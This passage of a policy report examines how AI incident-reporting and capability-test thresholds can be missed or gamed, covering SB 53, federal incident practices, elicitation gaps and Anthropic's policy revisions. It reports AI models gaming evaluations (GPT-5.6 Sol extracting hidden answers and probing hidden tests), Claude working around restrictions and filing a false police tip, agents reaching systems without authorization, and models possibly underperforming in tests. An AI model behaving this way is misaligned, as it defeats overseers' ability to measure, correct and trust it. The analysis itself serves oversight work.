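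We would expect a company to send its late reports in a single batch after repairing a broken data feed, but a company that had held them back on purpose could do the same. In its notice opening the inquiry, NHTSA did not allege that the delay was intentional. The order also had no count threshold for Tesla to stay under, because a single qualifying crash requires a report. Delay could still matter to Tesla, since NHTSA uses these reports to decide which vehicles to investigate.

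OpenAI's case in Australia is harder to interpret. In June 2026, its AI gained unauthorized access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI notified Australia in September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts 84 days from the breach to the notice. Without a discovery date, we can't tell whether OpenAI took nearly three months to notice the breach or noticed it quickly and then waited to report it. Only the second would be a reporting delay. The length of the gap doesn't show that OpenAI intended it, and there is no sign that a count or any other threshold was involved.

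The same article says that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Delays this long seem fairly common. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

### Closing the file before the count

If a rule ignores incidents that the developer closed before the review, an early repair can keep an incident out of the count permanently, whereas postponing a report only delays its entry. A regulator might reasonably adopt such a rule to reward quick repairs and spare inspectors from visiting problems that no longer exist.

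Suppose a developer has four incidents in the first quarter, and inspectors reviewing that quarter on day 100 count only the incidents still open. In all four, an AI agent reached an outside website through the same badly configured network gateway. The developer blocks the four websites one at a time and closes every incident by day 99. The count is now zero, but an agent can still reach a fifth website through the gateway. Fixing the gateway would also have brought the count to zero, so the rule gives no extra credit for the more thorough repair, which is usually slower and more expensive.

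SB 53 has no exclusion for repaired incidents, so a developer must still report any that qualify. But repair may affect the deadline, which shortens from 15 days to 24 hours when a developer discovers that an incident "poses" an imminent risk. A developer that shut the agent down within an hour could argue that the risk had passed and that it had the full 15 days. The shutdown would have reduced the risk if it worked, but if it only seemed to work, the authorities would learn of the danger two weeks late.

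Telling a narrow repair from a thorough one requires testing the repair. Three US agencies proposed such tests in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The agencies are NIST, which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

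Under the practices, before restarting an agent, companies should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. One way, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is to replay the agent's recorded actions. In the gateway example, the narrow repair would pass that test, because the replayed agent would try to reach a website that the developer had already blocked. A more useful practice here is to investigate similar agents for the same failure of control, which could lead the company to the gateway. The document also calls for an after-action report and a written record of the risk that the company accepts on restarting, so an inspector could examine more than the incident's "closed" status.

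Anthropic's response to the Philadelphia tip included both kinds of repair. It told the police that it had stopped the automated test and added a validation step for future ones, which should prevent a repeat of that mistake. It also traced most of the incidents it disclosed in October to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The training change addresses a cause shared by several incidents, but it takes longer and its success is harder to verify. Under a rule that ignored closed incidents, Anthropic could have closed the Philadelphia incident as soon as it stopped the test.

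### Which window an incident falls in

The four incidents give different counts depending on how the rule assigns them to a window:

| Method | Count | Inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter, by report date | 2 in the first quarter, 2 in the second | No |
| Calendar quarter, by date of occurrence | 4 in the first quarter | Yes |
| Rolling 90 days, by date of occurrence | 4 by day 88 | Yes |

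Counting by date of occurrence is enough to defeat the late reports in this example. It doesn't help with incidents that straddle the end of a quarter. If the four had happened on days 80, 85, 92 and 95, a calendar rule would count two in each quarter even if the developer reported every one within the hour. Nobody would have gamed anything, and the inspectors would still miss four incidents in 16 days. A rolling window solves this by counting back from each day t:

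N(t) = number of incidents that occurred after day t − 90 and no later than day t

In the original example, N reaches three on day 85, but the agency doesn't know that until the third report arrives on day 93. If the rule lets the agency act on a threshold crossed in the past, it can then count back and send the inspectors, so the developer gains only eight days.

A rolling window based on report dates would also catch this developer, because all four reports arrive within 90 days of one another. To escape it, the developer would have to hold the third report until day 165, 80 days after the incident and far beyond any deadline in the four rules compared above.

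The date of occurrence still comes from the developer's own records, so the federal practices also matter here. They call for companies to keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did.

These methods would produce different quarterly counts for the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* dates one of the 20 visa applications described in the first section to May and the other 19 to August. The Philadelphia tip came in July. Counting by date of occurrence puts the May application in the second quarter and everything else in the third, while counting by report date puts them all in the fourth.

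A company trying to stay below a quarterly threshold would space out its reports. Anthropic disclosed these incidents together, which would have raised a count based on report dates. No rule with a count threshold applied to them, and nothing in the record shows that the company delayed on purpose. In its report, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the company described the cases as having "minimal real-world impact". The White House said the company had discovered them in late September.

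California will soon publish figures with a similar weakness. From January 2027, its emergency office must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last one. Which report includes an incident will therefore depend on when officials reviewed it. The figures will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers won't be able to regroup the incidents by the year they happened.

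Large developers can also set the interval for another duty, which is to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for the state's reporting portal, gives the interval as three months or "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. No count currently depends on these summaries, but if a later rule based one on them, developers would already control the reporting interval.

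### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. The task force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. According to UA.News, whose account traces back to an Axios report, the task force did not state how compliance would be checked or what the penalty would be for failing to comply.

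The demand also left unclear whether "immediately" meant immediately after the incident, after somebody noticed it, or after the company had worked out what happened. Anthropic found its incidents in late September and told the task force about them on 9 October. Whether that was immediate depends on which of these events the delay is measured from.

CNA's September explainer found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behavior, so a company that saw such behavior in testing might have no clear obligation to make it public unless it also involved something like a data breach or harm to consumers. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the task force, later told CNBC that the government would pursue wrongdoing through the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. Those bodies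 can act against deception or crime, but a late report may not involve either.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, to design a process for companies to report "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" to the government. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House set up the group for 120 days, which would end in mid-February 2027.

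The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA came out the next day and are quite different in tone from the demand. They ask companies to meet their existing legal reporting duties and to voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with the agencies. They call for public disclosure "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, so the company decides the timing. The practices also ask each company to set up its own severity scoring, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work.

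By 12 November, Michael had reported progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, but the administration's account of that day's meeting did not announce a finished standard. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a separate NIST plan to update its guidance more broadly, which includes examining what reporting AI incidents require.

The wording of any federal standard could matter in California because SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this route would follow the federal deadline instead of California's 15-day one, and breaking the federal standard would violate California law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding,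 including its definition of when the reporting period starts, or its lack of one.

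## How can a dangerous-capability test stay below its threshold?

A capability score, unlike an incident, exists only if someone measures it. The developer usually builds and runs the test, and its choices, from picking the tasks to publishing the results, can move the score across the threshold even if the model stays the same.

Some of these choices matter much more than others, and an invented test helps to compare them. The test has 40 hacking tasks, and the developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model solves 20. The model has a true success rate of 55%, meaning the share of such tasks it would solve if the testers brought out everything it could do. If the tasks are equally hard and success on one doesn't affect the others, the score S follows a binomial distribution:

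P(S ≥ 20) = sum over k from 20 to 40 of C(40, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(40 − k) ≈ 0.79

So a careful developer with nothing to hide will still miss this model about one time in five, purely by chance.

### Choosing the tasks

Nobody can safely test whether a model could help someone start an epidemic, so developers use stand-ins, such as exam questions about virology. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why the results set only a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that breaks into a practice network can do at least that much, but one that fails might still have the ability, as Karnofsky warned, or might succeed with a kind of attack that the testers never considered. A tripwire rule nevertheless treats a low score as an upper bound.

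Removing tasks from a test can also keep a model below the threshold if the threshold isn't lowered to match. Suppose reviewers remove four of the 40 tasks because their answer keys are broken, which is good practice. If the threshold stays at 20, the model now has to solve 20 out of 36, and its chance of crossing drops from 79% to about 54%. Lowering the threshold to 18, still half the tasks, brings the chance back to about 78%. A developer could overlook that adjustment or deliberately leave it out.

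### Which version of the model

A developer can also test a different model from the one it releases. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the unfinished model. Testing an early checkpoint lets testers start sooner, but the released model may be more capable. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes an April 2025 Financial Times report, a former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models.

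The same report described a larger mismatch. OpenAI had committed to misuse tests that involved fine-tuning, but it had run them only on older, less capable models. Fine-tuning here means training a model further on specialist data to find out how capable it could become. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving a biology task but gave no such result for any newer model.

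Safeguards can make an even bigger difference. Developers train their released models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal usually looks like a failure in a capability test. If the model in the example refused a quarter of the tasks, its success rate would fall from 55% to about 41%, and its chance of crossing the threshold would fall to about 17%. The model would still have the knowledge, and anyone who got around the refusals could use it.

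Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) examined this gap for the AI safety research group FAR.AI in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated what four models knew from their answers to about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests like those a would-be weapon maker might send, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

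| Model | Correct on multiple choice | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% |

A test of compliance alone would have rated o1 and Gemini about the same, though o1 had much more relevant knowledge. Only the two OpenAI models would cross a threshold of 60% correct. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the team's own summary, describes that threshold as arbitrary, and 39 requests in one branch of chemistry can't establish how dangerous any of these models was. But the comparison shows that a score means little unless the developer specifies which version it tested.

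In early 2025, few companies reported dangerous-capability test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had done so for o1. Google had reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, though it let customers fine-tune the model in ways that could remove them. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't say how often it still refused. Meta published only one sentence about its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1.

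Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should measure both a model's dangerous knowledge and how reliably it refuses, even if one of these already gives a convincing reason to believe the model is safe. Today's refusal rate helps to predict whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model, and the knowledge score indicates how bad a failure of the safeguards would be. Someone could steal an unrestricted version made for testing, but they think strict access controls can manage that risk.

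Companies still use unrestricted versions of their models in some tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of covert influence campaigns that used a "helpful-only variant", a version with reduced safety training.

### How hard the testers try

Elicitation can change a score more than a new generation of models does. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A later project gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

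A far smaller drop in success rate could keep the model in the invented test below the threshold. If weaker elicitation cuts its success rate from 55% to 45%, its chance of solving at least 20 tasks falls from 79% to about 32%.

Results from 2025 suggest that company tests sometimes had gaps of this kind. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the earlier Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and there is no evidence that it wanted a low score. Still, the test setup seems to have mattered much more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about "a testing configuration".

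To avoid underestimating its models, OpenAI now runs capability tests at the models' maximum reasoning effort. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said this gives "an upper bound of capabilities". That claim is too strong if Barnett and Thiergart are right that nobody has a method to show that elicitation is complete, but more reasoning effort does make a low score more informative.

Developers don't always meet their own standard. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, his blog review of Anthropic's safety report, Mowshowitz describes a test of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically. The model was "under-elicited" enough to weaken Anthropic's confidence in the result, and Anthropic had no substitute test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy 50% on how well it justified its elicitation methods. The policy listed sensible methods,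 such as fine-tuning and letting the model use tools, but offered no evidence that they matched what real attackers would attempt.

A safety margin can compensate for weak elicitation if the developer knows roughly how weak it is. In the example, lowering the threshold from 20 tasks to 16 restores the chance of crossing it to about 79%, even at a success rate of 45%. But some harmless models will also cross the lower threshold, and their developers will pay for safeguards they don't need.

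Models may also underperform in tests of their own accord, which would lower the score without any decision by the developer.

### Less time to look

Good elicitation takes time, and testers say they are getting less time than before. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before release, but by April 2025 some testers had only days for o3, The Decoder reports. Some of the eight people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times described the testing as less thorough than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI also pointed to efficiency gains from automated testing. Automation could explain part of the reduction, because a computer can run a fixed set of questions much faster than people can, but it helps less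 with finding new ways to draw out a model's capabilities.

Outside testers had similar complaints in 2026. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and narrowed its assessment to fit. It got only four of those days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A voluntary industry standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

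Testers who have a model for a week may not be able to use it for the whole week. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes testers who share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that wider access would reduce false negatives, which are tests that miss a capability the model has.

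Shortening a test tends to lower the score, because testers with less time tend to find less. A short test period is not evidence of gaming, since a company racing its competitors would have reason to shorten testing even if no threshold existed. Some people want to set a minimum period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting with ten days of testing before a company can use a new checkpoint internally.

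OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. It also describes a safety review before each stage, from training to internal use to public release.

### Marking the answers

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same data. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

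The difficulty was that the model kept cheating, at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would mark its work. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under each way of treating these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
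|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Under a hypothetical rule with a 50-hour threshold, the model would be below the threshold by the first method and above it by the other two. The choice of method would also change how the model ranks against others. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

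METR's usual method is reasonable, since a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But finding and exploiting a hole in a test environment is also a skill, and it may be close to the skill that a hacking test is meant to measure. Discarding the attempts that involve cheating avoids that argument but leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the person who writes the prompt can influence the result.

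METR published all three estimates and said that none was robust. It used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A less open tester could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate without saying anything false.

Another scoring choice is how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt. It later recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic used a single attempt on comparable tests in 2025. If a model has a 45% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%.

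Giving a model several attempts at a task makes sense when testing for hacking, where an attacker can run the code and see at once whether it works. It makes less sense for a biological weapon, where a failed attempt could waste months and the person may not know what went wrong. The right number of attempts depends on the threat, so a developer should be able to justify its choice before seeing the scores.

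### Repeating the test

Any single run depends partly on luck, so repeating it is good practice. The developer then has to combine the results. For three independent runs of the 40-task test, the chance of crossing the threshold varies widely with the method:

| What counts as crossing | Success rate 55% | Success rate 45% |
|---|---|---|
| One run reaches 20 | 79% | 32% |
| Best of three reaches 20 | 99% | 68% |
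| Average of three reaches 20 | 88% | 16% |
| All three reach 20 | 49% | 3% |

Requiring all three runs to cross the threshold guards against a fluke, but with weak elicitation it also cuts the chance of crossing from 32% for a single run to about 3%. Averaging the runs is fairer because it reduces the effect of luck in both directions. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so real scores would vary somewhat less between runs than these do, but the methods would rank in the same order.

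A developer that ran the test three times and published only its lowest score would get exactly the figures in the bottom row, because all three runs reach 20 only when the lowest one does. The developer would not have to misstate anything, as long as nobody asked how many runs there had been.

The best evidence of companies choosing among private results comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking where they wanted high scores. Users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

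To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, so the higher score was luck. A company free to choose which score to publish would still have published the higher one. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

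The same arithmetic applies to danger tests, except that the developer wants a low score. If it tests ten equally capable versions of the 55% model once each, the chance that at least one scores below 20 is about 91%. It could release that version and truthfully report that it had passed, although it would be no safer than the other nine. There is no public evidence that any company has done this. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants. A log of every danger-test run, including abandoned ones, would serve the same purpose, and the regulator could see it even if the public couldn't.

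### How long a result stays true

A test result describes one version of a model on one date, while the developer keeps training new ones. Suppose the length of task that its newest model can complete doubles every four months. Over six months between tests, that length grows by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If the danger begins at tasks of 100 hours and the developer tests every six months, a score of 40 hours in January is already too high to wait for the next test. By July the developer's latest model would be at about 113 hours, and it would have been above 100 for some weeks without anyone knowing. To stay below 100 until the next test, the developer would have to act at about 35 hours. With a test every three months, it could wait until about 59.

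Uncertainty in measuring a model's capability can be larger than the growth from one model to the next. METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes, a nearly fivefold range. METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5-Thinking were unlikely to pose certain serious risks, and it treated the new model as one of those improvements. With this approach, testers don't have to start again with every release, but it depends on the improvements staying small.

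Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such margins can work reliably. A margin gives warning only if a milder, measurable ability appears well before the dangerous one. If both appear together, for instance because of a breakthrough in training, the first model to reach the warning score will already have the dangerous ability, and more frequent testing won't give any advance notice.

### When the test becomes too easy

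A model that gets nearly everything right on a test can't stay below its threshold, but the developer can stop treating the test as informative and decide by other means. Anthropic did this with a biology test for Claude Sonnet 3.7, saying that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. Later in 2025, it reported that the Claude 4 models were below the test's threshold, without repeating the warning.

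Developers are often right to retire an easy test. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark, in which case the score overstates what the models can do. A harder replacement can be expensive. The testing company EquiStamp considered building a tougher hacking test around unpublished security flaws. Its chief executive said each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

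Until a harder test exists, the developer relies on judgement. In July 2026, Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that the company was "going on vibes".

### From score to verdict

Many company thresholds are verbal descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad instruction. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many". OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra by combining benchmark scores with expert assessments, so S ≥ t describes only part of the decision.

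In 2025, AI developers were already publishing test scores without fully explaining how they led to their verdicts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four biology tests reported, but OpenAI still placed it below the High threshold and didn't explain which result would have changed that decision. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and published the results of six multiple-choice tests without a human score for comparison. Anthropic reported many results for Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't say which ones determined its verdict. DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to make its verdict plausible, though it didn't state a threshold for those either.

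Companies now explain their threshold judgements more fully. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 falls short of its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical and biological weapons, because it still has several weaknesses that kept an earlier model below the threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges "some uncertainty" about the same judgement, and it kept its existing biological safeguards in place for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into separate claims, includes a section on limitations, and records changes to the thresholds themselves. Outsiders can now dispute a particular step in the argument, but they still can't recalculate the verdict from the scores.

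Much of this uncertainty would remain even if every developer were scrupulous. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to test even the simplest AI systems well, and that results become more variable when testers move from single models to groups of agents. So two honest experts could look at the same scores and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

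Developers sometimes decide against their own commercial interest. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated that family of models as High in cybersecurity and biology but below High in AI self-improvement. In November, the company declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in self-improvement as well, and Critical in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, often criticizes OpenAI's safety work harshly but credits the company for "admitting this rather than dodging".

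## What happens when the developer also writes the threshold?

OpenAI wrote, and could rewrite, the thresholds it used to judge GPT-6.2 Astra. Other developers with safety frameworks are in the same position. A company can change its framework as soon as its leaders agree, whereas California's legislature has to pass a bill to change SB 53. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose each change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the same two officers also decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate.

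Suppose a new model solves 22 of the 40 hacking tasks in the previous section's invented test, two more than the threshold for stronger safeguards. The developer could avoid some or all of the burden without touching the model:

- It could raise the threshold to 25.
- It could keep the threshold at 20 but require weaker safeguards.
- It could add an exception, for instance if a rival has already released a similar model.
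- It could replace the score with a judgement about whether the model helps attackers "significantly".

Any of these changes could also be an honest correction of a bad rule. To tell the difference, we need to know how close the developer was to the threshold when it made the change, whether the change made the rule stricter or looser, and what reason the developer gave.

### Anthropic's nine versions

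Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, including five times between February and July 2026. It logs the changes publicly, which makes its framework easier to study than most.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced prespecified tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold; lengthened the testing interval; added a threshold for AI research |
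| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs; split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from a security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models; added regular Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
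| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report |

Version 2.0 replaced several numbers with judgements. The original policy had called for using 1% of computing power on elicitation, while the new version called for testers to match the effort that real attackers would make. Informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities replaced a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The new version also extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

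Anthropic had already missed some of the old requirements. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log that its latest tests in 2024 finished three days late, that some lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The company changed the rule in response to the missed deadline and the missing buffer, and began tracking the gaps in elicitation.

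Its reasons were sensible. The three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well, and nobody could confidently predict the right buffer. But a six-month interval also gives a model more time to pass a threshold unnoticed, and "informal estimates" are harder for outsiders to check than a factor of six.

The most awkwardly timed change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, when the company narrowed the ASL-3 requirement to protect a model's weights from theft. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all sophisticated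 insiders whether or not they worked for a government.

Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that weapon makers were more likely to get an unguarded model by using a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's refusals across many requests, than by stealing the weights. It also thought that so few employees could carry out such a theft that they added little to the risk.

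That argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard, and there is no evidence that it would have failed. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in March, when it published version 2.1, rather than in May, when it was about to need the safeguards. After loosening the ASL-3 requirements, Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold. It therefore did not game the threshold in the sense of keeping a model below it.

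### Promises that depend on rivals

Until 2026, Anthropic's central promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

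Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also made the promise to delay depend on the competition. For models that cross its threshold for automated AI research, the current text works out as follows:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic leads, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon catch up | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
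| Strong evidence shows that every rival at this level can contain the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |

The bottom row covers a race against a careless competitor, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. It is also the easiest row to end up in, because the other two require clear or strong evidence about companies that keep most of their work secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation applies.

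Anthropic argues in its defence that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but he argues that it broke promises others had relied on. He thinks this makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. His follow-up post describes the new version as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time, so that everything depends on trust.

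Mowshowitz also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued early on for tripwires and has since joined Anthropic, advocated the rewrite. Karnofsky now considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. The current policy reflects that preference. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, and Anthropic grades itself on them. The company will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because the company can't meet it.

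OpenAI added an exception earlier, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind made a related point in its framework of February 2025, that one company's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them.

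OpenAI's exception lets it weaken its safeguards, while Anthropic's removes a promise to wait for them. In both cases the developer judges whether the exception applies. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is valuable because outsiders would at least know it had used the clause. But a developer could be "more protective" than a rival with almost no safeguards and still have weak ones. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, which could change or remove the clause.

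### When has AI research doubled its speed?

Applying Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research takes a lot of judgement, even though the threshold is a precise-looking number. The company worries that AI could speed up AI development so much that every other danger arrives before anyone can prepare for it.

A model crossed an earlier version of the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore taken the cautious step of committing to a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level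 threshold, although it keeps a separate category for misaligned AI systems that could carry out sabotage.

Anthropic will now consider the research threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires

r ≥ 2 × max(b, f)

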